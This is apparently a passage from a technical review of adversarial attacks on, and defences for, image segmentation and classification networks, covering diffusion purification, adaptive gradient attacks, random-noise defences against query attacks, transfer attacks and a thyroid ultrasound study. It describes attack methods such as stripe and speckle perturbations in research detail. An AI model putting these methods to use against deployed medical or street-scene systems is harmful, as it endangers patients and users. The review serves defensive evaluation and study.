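| Attack | No defence | Pix2Pix | TGDN | UAD-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78.9 / 62.8 | 79.0 / 63.0 | 80.9 / 64.7 | 81.8 / 65.2 |
| IFGSM | 64.3 / 49.4 | 67.0 / 52.4 | 67.8 / 52.5 | 79.5 / 63.5 |
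| CW | 59.2 / 46.0 | 63.1 / 49.3 | 64.1 / 48.2 | 77.8 / 62.0 |
| Jitter | 78.0 / 62.1 | 78.8 / 62.7 | 80.4 / 64.2 | 81.8 / 65.2 |
| TPGD | 70.6 / 55.1 | 70.7 / 56.0 | 70.5 / 55.4 | 81.7 / 65.1 |
| Mixcut | 47.7 / 30.5 | 55.8 / 37.9 | 59.0 / 40.6 | 70.6 / 51.7 |
| Mixup | 48.2 / 30.9 | 53.3 / 35.2 | 56.7 / 38.3 | 72.2 / 54.0 |

UAD-RS performed best in every comparison. It recovered 76% of the F1 score lost to the CW attack and 58% of that lost to Mixcut. Pix2Pix and TGDN recovered much less.

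The second dataset, Zurich Summer, has 20 satellite images and eight classes. PSPNet scores 75.8 / 67.9 on clean images.

| Attack | No defence | Pix2Pix | UAD-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 71.7 / 64.5 | 70.4 / 61.4 | 73.3 / 65.5 |
| IFGSM | 61.4 / 55.8 | 64.8 / 55.6 | 69.2 / 61.8 |
| CW | 56.6 / 51.5 | 61.7 / 52.0 | 67.0 / 60.0 |
| Jitter | 71.3 / 64.2 | 70.5 / 61.6 | 73.4 / 65.7 |
| TPGD | 67.9 / 61.8 | 68.6 / 58.8 | 72.4 / 64.4 |
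| Mixcut | 58.2 / 49.7 | 62.4 / 48.6 | 61.5 / 51.1 |
| Mixup | 54.9 / 47.9 | 51.7 / 41.0 | 53.1 / 42.7 |

This table leaves out TGDN because Yu and colleagues report the same figures for it on Zurich as on Vaihingen, and some of them exceed the clean score. The Zurich figures are probably a copying error.

The gains on Zurich are smaller, and purification lowered F1 from 47.9 to 42.7 under Mixup. It also lowered F1 for FCN-8s under Mixcut, from 55.1 to 50.5. Yu and colleagues note that the method works poorly on images with very bright pixels, which are common in this dataset, because the noise affects bright and dark areas unevenly.

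They computed the white-box attacks on the bare networks and report no attack through the purifier, so all these scores apply only to an attacker unaware of the defence. Some of the attacks also look weak. On Vaihingen, transfer attacks damaged PSPNet's results more than white-box attacks did, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign. Unless the budgets differed, the white-box attacks were far from the strongest possible.

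A purifier's performance also depends on its training images. In a scene classification test, Yu and colleagues trained the diffusion model on one aerial dataset and used it on another. Accuracy under the CW attack was 15 to 21 points lower than with a diffusion model trained on the second dataset.

### Medical images and Segment Anything

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models as a Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2023) applies diffusion purification to medical images, but tests it on classifying tissue as metastatic or not, rather than on segmentation. The paper presents the purifier's randomness as an advantage because it makes reliable attacks harder to design. The randomness does have this effect, but it also makes it harder to test the defence reliably.

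For segmentation, the closest medical evidence is the certified work of Laousy and colleagues, which covers only very small perturbations.

Segment Anything (SAM), Meta's general-purpose model, outlines whatever object a user clicks on. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) presents an attack on SAM and leaves defences such as input transformations to future work. *Attack for Defense* (2025) defends SAM against badly placed clicks. It trains one agent to disrupt a good set of clicks and another to remove the harmful ones. The method does not change the image, so it does not protect against perturbed pixels.

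### Differentiating through the purifier

Tests on classifiers became much stricter. Nie and colleagues already attacked the purifier and classifier together, averaging gradients over 20 random draws (EOT). Their defence, DiffPure, kept 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size without extra data. On ImageNet at 4/255, it kept 40.9% with a ResNet-50 classifier.

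Ordinary backpropagation through the reverse process takes a lot of memory because it has to store the diffusion model's internal values at every step, and there may be a hundred steps or more. Nie and colleagues avoided this by using the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation and stores almost nothing. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy is limited by the numerical solver.

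When they replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic version, accuracy under attack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%, though clean accuracy rose slightly. They concluded that randomness makes the defence stronger. But randomness could also have made the attack's gradients worse, in which case the 70.6% would overstate the defence's robustness.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) avoids the memory problem by computing gradients through a shortened "surrogate" process, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps. The attacker then uses the resulting perturbation against the full process. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.4% when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.8% when it used surrogate gradients.

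The fall was larger for GDMP, a purifier that steers each reverse step back towards the input so as to preserve its content. Its accuracy had been 75.6% under BPDA and dropped to 24.1% with surrogate gradients. Lee and Kim then varied the steering:

| Steering towards the input | Clean | BPDA | Surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| By squared error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
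| By structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

The three versions look equally robust under BPDA, but with better gradients, the version that preserves the image best is by far the weakest, presumably because it also preserves the perturbation. This is a problem for segmentation, where an operator would want this kind of steering to keep boundaries in place.

Lee and Kim also found that AutoAttack, the standard choice, is too weak a test of purification. DiffPure's accuracy was 63.6% under AutoAttack, 17 points higher than under PGD with EOT. Contrary to what Nie and colleagues had reported, purification did not combine well with adversarial training: adding a purifier to an adversarially trained classifier lowered its accuracy under attack from 69.0% to 58.2%. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT, using the full gradient where memory allows and surrogate gradients otherwise.

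*ADBM* (2024) reports a similar figure for DiffPure, whose accuracy fell to 45.8% under an attack that used full gradients and many random draws. To save memory, the attack used checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest while calculating the gradient.

### One purification or ten

A random purifier may succeed on an image in one run and fail on the same image in the next. Most tests purified the final attacked image only once. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) criticised this because a real attacker can submit the same image again.

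Suppose a model segments a purified copy of an attacked image correctly 90% of the time. A single test will probably count this as a success for the defence. If the attacker can submit the image ten times, the chance that all ten outputs are correct is only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, but a majority vote over ten purified copies will be correct more than 99% of the time. The same defence can therefore look robust or fragile depending on how the operator uses it.

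Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) measured both in *DiffBreak*, after correcting the gradients. They found errors in all earlier implementations of checkpointing for purifiers. In one common software library, for example, rounding made the recomputed steps use slightly different times from the original ones. The table combines their results with those of Lee and Kim, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The classifiers and attacks vary, so small differences between results mean little.

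| Attacker's gradients | The defence succeeds if | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjoint (DiffPure) or BPDA (GDMP) | one purification is right | 74.4% | 75.6% |
| Surrogate, Lee and Kim | one purification is right | 46.8% | 24.1% |
| Corrected, Kassis and colleagues | one purification is right | 48.1% | 19.5% |
| Corrected, Kassis and colleagues | all ten are right | 17.2% | 7.0% |
| Corrected, Kassis and colleagues | the majority of ten is right | 39.5% | 16.8% |

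Voting restores much of DiffPure's accuracy but takes ten times as much computation. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255 and eight purified copies of each image, DiffPure's accuracy was 12% to 21% when every copy had to be classified correctly and 30% to 33% when a vote decided the label.

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. The diffusion model is itself a neural network with exploitable errors. Defenders had assumed that it always returns a natural image, so an attacker could only try to get a perturbation past it. An attack that follows the gradient through the whole system instead changes the input to make the diffusion model generate an image that the classifier gets wrong. The paper's theorem shows that the attack optimises in this direction, not that it must succeed, so the argument depends mainly on the measurements.

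Their strongest attack replaces the norm bound with a limit on LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people. It filters the image with small kernels that vary from pixel to pixel, producing smooth, low-frequency changes that survive added noise better than fine ones. Against this attack, DiffPure kept about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. These figures are not comparable with the L∞ results, because individual pixels may change by more than 8/255. They do suggest that purifiers, like the earlier filters that remove fine detail, are vulnerable to smooth changes.

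MimicDiffusion, a newer purifier, lost the most accuracy. It generates the image from pure noise and uses the input only to steer the process through a gradient. An attacker therefore has to differentiate that gradient, which standard software does not do by default. The original tests left out these derivatives, so the attacker had no meaningful signal, and accuracy under attack was 92.7%. With the derivatives restored, it fell to 25.8% under a majority vote and to 2.7% when every copy had to be right.

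### The purifiers of 2025 and 2026

Defenders have responded with better purifiers and, mostly, better tests. *ADBM* trains the reverse process to restore the clean originals from noisy attacked images, instead of relying on a model trained only on clean images. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) adds strong noise only to the regions that most influence the classifier and weaker noise elsewhere. This approach suits classification better than segmentation, where every region needs a label.

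By contrast, *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) added far more noise. Its best setting on CIFAR-10 was a standard deviation of 16 for pixel values between −1 and 1, while DiffPure's setting is equivalent to about 0.33 on the same scale. So much noise leaves little of the image, so NADD steers the early reverse steps towards a target near the input. The target is the input plus a random vector, whose length has an upper limit to preserve the image content and a lower limit to keep the perturbation from returning. The steering has to stop before the reverse process ends. When it continued, the model rebuilt the perturbation and accuracy under attack fell almost to zero.

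NADD kept 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, which Nguyen and colleagues call a record and which is 2 points above Lee and Kim's purifier. They label both figures as AutoAttack results, but Lee and Kim obtained theirs with PGD and EOT, the stronger attack on random purifiers. If the label on NADD's figure is right, NADD faced the weaker attack, so the comparison favours it. The choice of attack makes a large difference on CIFAR-10, where NADD kept 71.1% under AutoAttack but 59.5% under PGD with EOT. The latter figure is higher than DiffPure's (46.8%) but lower than that of adversarial training (66.0%).

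Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, treat purification as an optimisation problem. At each iteration, TARO adds two different amounts of noise to the current image and denoises both copies. The heavily noised copy gives a coarse result $u_c$ with little of the perturbation, and the lightly noised one gives a fine result $u_f$ with more detail. TARO then moves the image towards

$$u = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

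When γ is between 0 and 1, this is an average of the two. A γ of 1.5 worked best against L∞ attacks, and it exaggerates the detail that the coarse version lacks. A variant, TARO-AA, adds a model trained on adversarial examples to learn what perturbations look like.

The table compares the test protocols of the two 2026 purifiers. All attacks targeted the purifier and classifier together and averaged over random draws.

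| Purifier | Dataset | Attack | Gradient | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NADD | ImageNet | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Full | 512 | 44.2% |
| NADD | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 8/255 | Full | 512 | 59.5% |
| TARO, 2 levels | CIFAR-10 | PGD, 8/255 | One-step approximation | – | 88.3% |
| TARO, 2 levels | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Full | 128 | 71.1% |
| TARO-AA, 2 levels | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Full | 128 | 87.5% |
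| TARO-AA, 2 levels | CIFAR-10 | Low-frequency | – | 64 | 90.1% |

The 88.3% for plain TARO is hard to trust, because the attack approximated the gradient of a long optimisation with a single step. When AutoAttack used the full gradient, accuracy was 17 points lower, even though AutoAttack is normally the weaker attack. TARO-AA did better, losing only a few points of its 91% clean accuracy under the full-gradient attack. It also withstood the low-frequency attack, which reduced a version of DiffPure to 0% in the same test.

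There are still reasons to be cautious about this result. The main tests omit the combination Lee and Kim recommend, PGD with EOT and the full gradient. The samples are small, and with 128 images an accuracy of 71% is uncertain by about 8 points either way. MimicDiffusion looked just as strong until someone else computed its gradients. Wesego and Rooshenas themselves warn that purifiers with an inner optimisation loop can appear far more robust than they are if the attack omits the higher-order derivatives.

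Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to NADD's noise and steering for future work. An attacker could, for example, target the steering, through which most of the input's content gets back into the image.

### The time to purify a street scene

Nie and colleagues conceded that DiffPure was too slow for real-time use, and speed has since improved more clearly than robustness. Nguyen and colleagues timed several purifiers on 256 × 256 ImageNet images, using one H100 graphics card. Lee and Kim's purifier, which repeats the process eight times, took 47 seconds per image, while DiffPure took 4.1 seconds and NADD took 1.1. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025), in *DBLP*, report about 0.2 seconds. They distilled a diffusion model into a network that needs far fewer steps, and they guide it with edge maps of the input. Edge maps might help preserve boundaries for segmentation, but maps drawn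 from an attacked image could carry part of the perturbation.

Street scenes are much larger than these images. A Cityscapes photograph of 2048 × 1024 pixels contains 32 tiles of 256 × 256. Purifying them one after another would take about 25 minutes with Lee and Kim's method, just over 2 minutes with DiffPure, 35 seconds with NADD and 6 seconds with DBLP, if its timing applies to tiles of this size. A majority vote over ten copies would take ten times as long. An operator could shrink the photograph first, as Laousy and colleagues did, but this would lose some detail.

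The computing time that purification requires also limits testing. PGD with 200 iterations and 20 random draws runs the purifier 4,000 times per image, with a backward pass each time, which is why researchers use a few hundred small images or fewer. The same attack on one Cityscapes photograph would need 128,000 purified tiles. At NADD's speed, this would take about 38 hours on one GPU, not counting the backward passes. Shorter attacks on smaller crops would be practical, and for UAD-RS they would be enough to show whether its gains hold against an attacker who knows about the purifier.

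## 2021–2026: defences against black-box attackers

The attackers who broke diffusion purifiers had the weights of every network involved. An operator who offers segmentation as an online service can keep the weights private, which limits attackers to query and transfer attacks. Since 2021, researchers have proposed defences designed only to stop such attackers. The simplest adds a little random noise to every incoming image, but its developers tested it only on classifiers. The closest work on segmentation is the 2026 thyroid ultrasound study, which tested three simple defences against query attacks.

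### How noise misleads a query attacker

Query attackers work by trial and error. Let f(x) be a classifier's probability for the correct class minus its highest probability for any other class, so that the attack succeeds once f falls below zero. The attacker picks a random direction u, sends both x and a slightly altered image x + μu, and compares the answers. Some attacks keep the alteration if f fell and discard it otherwise. Others turn the difference into an estimate of the gradient,

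$$g = \frac{f(x+\mu u) - f(x)}{\mu}\,u$$

and average it over many directions. Either way, the attacker relies on a small difference between two answers.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to each image that arrives. The attacker then sees

$$f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1) - f(x+\nu v_2)$$

where v₁ and v₂ are separate random draws, so the effect of u is mixed up with the effect of the noise.

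Byun, Go and Kim (2021) studied the same defence in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*. With ν = 0.01 on a 0–1 scale (about 2.5 grey levels out of 255), the noise typically shifted f by 0.04 on CIFAR-10 images. The difference between two noisy answers then has a standard deviation of 0.04 × √2 ≈ 0.057. If an alteration really lowers f by 0.01, f will still appear to rise in 43% of trials, and the attacker will discard a useful step.

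Noise this weak changed the label of only 2% of clean images, so ordinary users notice little. It affects attackers who see only the final label more, because their searches stay close to the boundary between two classes, where the noise changed the label in about a quarter of queries.

On ImageNet, the noise lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy only from 76.1% to 75.5%. Byun and colleagues ran six query attacks against the model, with up to 20,000 queries per image and an L2 budget of 5. The noise reduced the attacks' average success rate from 87.9% to 10.0%. Random resizing and padding, the 2017 defence of Xie and colleagues, reduced it to 22.5%.

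### Recovering the signal with more queries

An attacker who knows about the noise can send the same image several times and average the answers, which is EOT carried out with queries. In the example above, averaging ten answers per image reduces the share of wrong decisions from 43% to 29%, and reducing it to 2.5% takes about 120.

Averaging therefore leaves the attacker fewer queries for further steps. Qin and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet with ν = 0.02, an L∞ budget of 0.05 and a fixed total of 10,000 queries. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

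| Attack | 1 answer per image | 5 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 65% | 80% | 83% |
| SignHunter | 47% | 54% | 57% |
| Bandit | 40% | 48% | 51% |
| NES | 24% | 23% | 22% |

Square and SignHunter are search attacks, while Bandit and NES estimate gradients. Averaging did not help NES because it left too few steps for an attack that needs many. When the total number of queries rose in proportion to the number of repeats, NES's success rate reached 31%.

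Byun and colleagues tested averaging with HopSkipJump, an attack that sees only final labels. Against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, it succeeded on 89.2% of images with 10,000 queries. With noise of 0.01, the results were:

| Total queries | No repeats | 5 repeats | 10 repeats | 20 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | – | – |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 27.3% | – |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | – | 34.9% | 34.0% |
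| 200,000 | 31.0% | – | – | 46.6% |

They conclude from the smaller totals that averaging has limited value. The lower rows look worse for the defender, because the attack levels off at about 31% without repeats but keeps improving with them. The defence forces an attacker to make at least twenty times as many queries, which is useful if the operator can limit queries and much less so if not.

Byun and colleagues also argue that averaging cannot fully succeed, because the average output for noisy images differs from the output for the clean image. Their simplest example is F(x) = xᵀx, where noise of standard deviation σ adds dσ² on average in d dimensions. But that offset is the same at every x, so it cancels when the attacker compares two images. More generally, the attacker wants to fool the defended system, and the average noisy output describes that system better than the noiseless output.

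A defence that votes over many noisy copies of the input does some of this averaging for the attacker, as Qin and colleagues note of randomized smoothing. The smoothing guarantee still holds within the certified radius, but for larger perturbations the vote gives the attacker a steadier answer than a single noisy prediction would.

### Larger steps and stronger searches

The attacker can also make each trial alteration larger, so that its effect stands out from the noise. Qin and colleagues show that the defence's effectiveness depends largely on the ratio ν/μ, where ν is the size of the noise and μ is the size of the alteration. With both at 0.01, NES succeeded on almost all CIFAR-10 images. However, the attacker cannot increase μ indefinitely, because larger alterations give cruder gradient estimates.

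Their theorem gives an upper bound on the number of queries a gradient-estimating attacker needs, and this bound grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)². An upper bound doesn't show how many queries the attacker must make, so the case for the defence depends on the experiments.

In the fairest of these, Qin and colleagues tuned both μ and the number of repeats for each attack. Noise of 0.02 lowered a ResNet-50's clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 73.0%. It reduced Bandit's success rate from 98% to 46%, but Square's only from 100% to 90%. Noise worked better on an adversarially trained network, which tolerates more of it. On that network, noise of 0.05 reduced Square's success rate from 84% to 61% and lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points.

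Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, found the same weakness with only 1,000 queries per image. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.01 reduced Square's success rate from 99% to 81% under an L∞ budget of 0.05, and from 88% to 25% under an L2 budget. The L∞ version is probably less affected because it keeps every change at the edge of the budget, so one trial can change a whole block of pixels by several times the noise. Square was not among the six attacks behind the 10.0% average of Byun and colleagues.

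Javeri and colleagues propose altering the model's output instead of the input image. Their defence keeps the top label but changes the probabilities so that a gradient estimated from them points away from the true one. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, the defence cut the Square attack's success rate from 98% to 34%. Two adaptive versions of Square did worse than the plain attack, at 30% and 24%, which suggests they were poorly suited to the defence. One of them averages ten outputs for the same image, but the defence is deterministic, so all ten are identical.

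Changing the probabilities would not protect a segmentation service that returns only a mask, because the mask contains no probabilities to change.

### Query attacks on segmentation networks

A mask gives an attacker far more information than a single label. A classifier's label stays the same until the image crosses a decision boundary, but a mask changes a few pixels at a time, so the attacker can use the number of changed pixels as a score. Random noise may also be less effective against this score, since its effects in distant parts of the image partly cancel in the total. The noise experiments above didn't test this because they all used classifiers.

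Chen, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, were the first to attack segmentation networks using only the predicted labels. Label-only attacks on classifiers usually start from a heavily altered image that the network misclassifies, then shrink the alteration while keeping the error. This fails for segmentation because the network labels pixels correctly again as the alteration shrinks. A new alteration can also undo the damage of an earlier one.

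The Discrete Linear Attack adds stripes to the clean image by raising or lowering the pixel values in each row, or each column, by the full budget. For the first fifth of the queries, it tries random stripe patterns and keeps the one that lowers mIoU most. It then reverses the stripes in ever smaller parts of the image, keeping each reversal that lowers mIoU further. The table gives mIoU on 150 Cityscapes images after 50 queries at ε = 8/255.

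| Network | Clean | Square | Bandit | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet | 77.8 | 48.5 | 20.8 | 2.1 |
| DeepLabV3 | 77.7 | 54.5 | 29.9 | 1.8 |
| MaskFormer | 73.9 | 50.9 | 26.9 | 2.8 |
| SegFormer | 80.4 | 56.7 | 39.4 | 18.1 |

On ADE20K, which has more varied scenes, the stripes did less damage. They cut PSPNet's score from 37.7 to 10.2 and SegFormer's from 43.7 to 28.9.

Nearly all the damage comes from the stripes themselves rather than from the search for a good pattern, which needs very little feedback. SegFormer's mIoU on Cityscapes was 18.9 after 10 queries, 18.1 after 50 and 17.8 after 200. Disrupting the search would therefore do little to protect the model, and a limit on queries would have to be extremely strict. A blur or median filter might work better, since many of the stripes are only a pixel wide, but an attacker who sent queries through the filter could switch to wider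 ones.

*SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) instead changes a small share of the pixels, with no limit on how much each one changes. It uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that chooses pixels separately within each predicted class, because a search over the whole image uses too many queries on a few easy regions. The agent is rewarded for the net number of pixels whose labels differ from the network's first prediction. An earlier reward counted every label change, including those that made a wrong label right again.

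The attack cut PSPNet's mIoU on Cityscapes from 79.3 to 5.7 with about 1,000 queries per image, changing 3.5% of the pixels. Transformers were more robust, with SegFormer falling from 80.2 to 34.1 and SETR from 78.0 to 48.1. An attacker does not need the true labels, which Song and colleagues used only to measure the damage afterwards.

### Perturbations from a substitute network

A transfer attacker computes the perturbation without querying the target model, so noise in the model's answers cannot mislead them. Byun and colleagues therefore expected noise to give no protection against transfer attacks. Noise alone failed against an attack that combines queries with gradients from substitute networks.

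For segmentation, the attacker's main problem is that perturbations fit the source network too closely. Arnab and colleagues found a similar problem between scales of the same network. In *Transferable Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2023) computed perturbations on one Cityscapes network, DeepLabv3 with a ResNet-50 backbone, and tested them on two others. All the attacks had a budget of 8/255, and the iterative ones ran for 10 steps. A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means the attacked image is closer to the original. The other columns give mIoU, which was between 73 and 78 on clean images.

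| Attack | PSNR | Source network | ResNet-101 target | MobileNet target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 30.1 | 28.3 | 38.9 | 28.3 |
| PGD | 39.9 | 1.1 | 29.9 | 39.9 |
| SegPGD | 40.3 | 2.1 | 35.5 | 47.7 |
| PGD with random resizing | 39.9 | 1.8 | 19.3 | 25.8 |
| PGD with momentum | 32.9 | 1.4 | 14.0 | 17.5 |
| Resizing, momentum and blurred gradients | 33.0 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 7.9 |

PGD ruins the source network's predictions, but the MobileNet target keeps more than half its accuracy. Adding momentum greatly improves transfer, though some of that gain may come from using more of the perturbation budget, since a 7 dB drop in PSNR means a perturbation about 2.2 times as large. Random resizing more clearly helps the attack, because it lowers the scores on both targets without changing PSNR.

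The attacker randomly resizes the image before computing each gradient, and some defences alter their input in the same way. Blurring the gradients makes the perturbation smoother, so it should survive a blur filter better. A perturbation built to transfer may therefore withstand these defences even if the attacker does not know about them. This is a conjecture, because the networks in these tests had no defence.

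Adversarial perturbations still transfer poorly between very different architectures. On Pascal VOC, a PGD perturbation computed on a ResNet-50 network lowered the mIoU of an older VGG-based network by only 13%. *SegTrans* (2025) attributes such failures to differences in how networks use context. It improves transfer by computing gradients on varied copies of the image that keep only local information.

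In medical imaging, an attacker may not need a substitute model. Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?*, tested a U-Net that outlines cell nuclei. Generic black-box attacks lowered its IoU by about 3.5%. Rebuilding each image without its finest detail lowered it by nearly 20% and required no queries or gradients. A denoising filter also removes fine detail, so using one as a defence could noticeably reduce some networks' segmentation accuracy.

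### Two query attacks on thyroid ultrasound

Dietrich and McShannon used a public Stanford collection of ultrasound clips showing 192 thyroid nodules in 167 patients. They trained a U-Net on 140 nodules, validated it on 21 and tested it on 31, with no patient in more than one group. They shrank each image to 256 × 256 pixels and attacked the middle frame of each test clip.

The attacker can send images and receives only a yes-or-no mask. Dietrich and McShannon argue that this is realistic for cloud services that accept uploads and for hospital image archives with built-in AI. Each attack used 500 queries per clip, in 50 rounds of 10 candidates. It drew random settings for the perturbation, scored each candidate and kept the most damaging one.

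The speckle attack imitates the grainy noise that all ultrasound images contain. It multiplies the image by smoothed random noise, which is strongest near the edge of the predicted nodule. The frequency attack splits the image into waves and randomly shifts those in a middle frequency band, which contains much of the tissue texture.

Both attacks evaluated candidates by their Dice score against the radiologists' true mask, which a real attacker would rarely have. Dietrich and McShannon acknowledge this and describe the experiment as a worst-case stress test. A real attacker could instead compare candidates with the network's first prediction, as Song and colleagues did. This would probably weaken the attack only slightly when the first prediction is good, and more when it is poor.

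In other ways the attacks are far from the worst case. Their search is crude, picking the best of a few hundred random candidates. Dietrich and McShannon compared them with SimBA, a general-purpose attack that changes one pixel at a time, which lowered the Dice score by only 0.01. They take this as evidence that attacks designed for ultrasound are more effective. But SimBA could test at most 500 of 65,536 pixels and, judging by the size of its perturbations, changed only about 34. The stripe attack, which did most of its damage to street scenes within 10 queries, would have been a much harder comparison.

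### What the three defences recovered

The defences had the following settings, which Dietrich and McShannon fixed in advance:

- **Randomized preprocessing** rescales five copies by random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, blurs them by random widths between 0.3 and 1.5 pixels, and averages the probability maps.
- **Denoising** uses a Gaussian blur 1 pixel wide before the 3 × 3 median filter, and runs the network once.
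- **The consistency-weighted ensemble** makes five copies with random shifts of up to 4 pixels, rescaling of up to 7%, slight blur, weak noise and small changes in brightness. A majority vote gives a provisional mask. The ensemble then averages the five probability maps, with more weight where a map agrees with the majority.

The weighting can make only a limited difference, because the ensemble lies between a plain average, if all copies have equal weight, and a majority vote, if dissenting copies have none.

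The table shows averages over the 31 test images. Precision is the share of predicted nodule pixels that are correct, and recall is the share of true nodule pixels that the network finds.

| Image | Defence | Dice | Precision | Recall | HD95 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 32.9 |
| Clean | Randomized preprocessing | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 37.1 |
| Clean | Denoising | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 40.8 |
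| Clean | Ensemble | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 37.3 |
| Speckle attack | None | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 47.6 |
| Speckle attack | Randomized preprocessing | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 48.3 |
| Speckle attack | Denoising | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 49.6 |
| Speckle attack | Ensemble | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 49.1 |
| Frequency attack | None | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 40.9 |
| Frequency attack | Randomized preprocessing | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 43.7 |
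| Frequency attack | Denoising | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 48.5 |
| Frequency attack | Ensemble | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 43.3 |

Recovery rates against the speckle attack were 29% for randomized preprocessing, 36% for denoising and 28% for the ensemble. Against the frequency attack, they were 17%, 21% and 8%, and none of these gains was statistically significant.

Dietrich and McShannon calculate a recovery rate for each image and average the results, which gives extra influence to images the attack barely harmed. Under the frequency attack, denoising therefore has a higher recovery rate than randomized preprocessing, although its average gain in Dice is slightly smaller (0.015 against 0.016).

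### More nodule found, and more false alarms

The defences mostly work by making the predicted nodule larger. Under the frequency attack, denoising raised recall from 0.68 to 0.75, close to its value on clean images, but lowered precision from 0.71 to 0.67, so the Dice score barely changed. Dietrich and McShannon suggest this trade-off may still be worthwhile where missing part of a nodule is worse than outlining too much.

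The same shift appears on clean images, where denoising raised recall by 0.05 and lowered precision by 0.05, so it seems to be a general effect of the filter rather than a repair of the attack's damage. Lowering the 0.5 threshold at which a pixel counts as nodule might have a similar effect without any filter, so the undefended network with a lower threshold would have been a useful control.

The speckle results are harder to explain this way. Recall rose by 0.09 to 0.14 and precision rose slightly, whereas enlarging the mask would normally lower precision. Here the defences probably removed some of the perturbation's effect.

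### How much 31 images can show

Dietrich and McShannon compared each image with and without a defence, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Because they made six comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.05/6 = 0.0083. Against the speckle attack, all three defences met this standard, with p-values between 0.0002 and 0.0017. The ranking of the defences is much less certain, because their average gains ranged from 0.08 to 0.10 and the 95% confidence interval for denoising alone runs from 0.06 to 0.15.

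Against the frequency attack, the p-values were between 0.18 and 0.36. Dietrich and McShannon call this result inconclusive because they estimate that a test with 31 images had less than a 5% chance of detecting effects as small as those they observed. By a standard approximation, a test would need more than 500 nodules to have an 80% chance of detecting the largest of these effects, which is well over twice the number in the whole collection.

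Such a small gain would hardly matter in a clinic, but the confidence interval for randomized preprocessing runs from −0.03 to +0.07. The defence might therefore recover more than half of the 0.11 that the attack removed, or it might slightly worsen the results.

### Boundary errors behind a stable Dice score

Dietrich and McShannon describe the defences' harm to performance on clean images as negligible. This is true of the Dice score, which changed by at most 0.003. But the defences raised the boundary error (HD95) in all nine combinations of image and defence in the table, even under the speckle attack, where Dice clearly improved.

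Even the undefended network's error on clean images is 33 pixels, an eighth of the image's width. This more likely reflects patches wrongly marked as nodule far from the real one, or large missing parts, since slightly blurred outlines could not produce so large an error. A small false patch hardly affects Dice but can raise HD95 a lot. False patches would also fit the drop in precision on clean images.

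The rise in HD95 is still weak evidence. The nine comparisons are not independent because they use the same 31 nodules, and the study reports no significance test for HD95. Dietrich and McShannon attribute most of the variation in the clean scores to one clip with a small, fragmented nodule. The largest average rise on clean images, 8 pixels with denoising, totals about 250 pixels over 31 images. A single clip could account for all of it, since the image diagonal is 362 pixels. The median change, or the change for each clip, would show whether one did. This matters because doctors use the outline to measure a nodule and judge whether it has grown.

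### What an adaptive test would have to include

The attacker in this study never queried a defended system, so the test measures whether a defence can disrupt an existing perturbation, but not whether it can stop an attacker from finding one through queries.

The published recovery rates for the random defences don't reflect the main benefit that Qin and colleagues and Byun and colleagues claim for randomness. An attacker who queried the ensemble would get a slightly different mask each time and might keep the wrong candidate perturbations. The rates could therefore understate how well these defences work against an attacker who doesn't know about them and has to search by querying the defended model. However, averaging over five copies makes the masks vary less, which helps the attacker.

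Denoising lacks this advantage because it gives the same mask every time for a given input. An attacker could run the same search through the filter with no extra effort, and the search would favour perturbations that survive it. Denoising had the best Dice score under the speckle attack, but it is probably also the easiest defence to adapt to.

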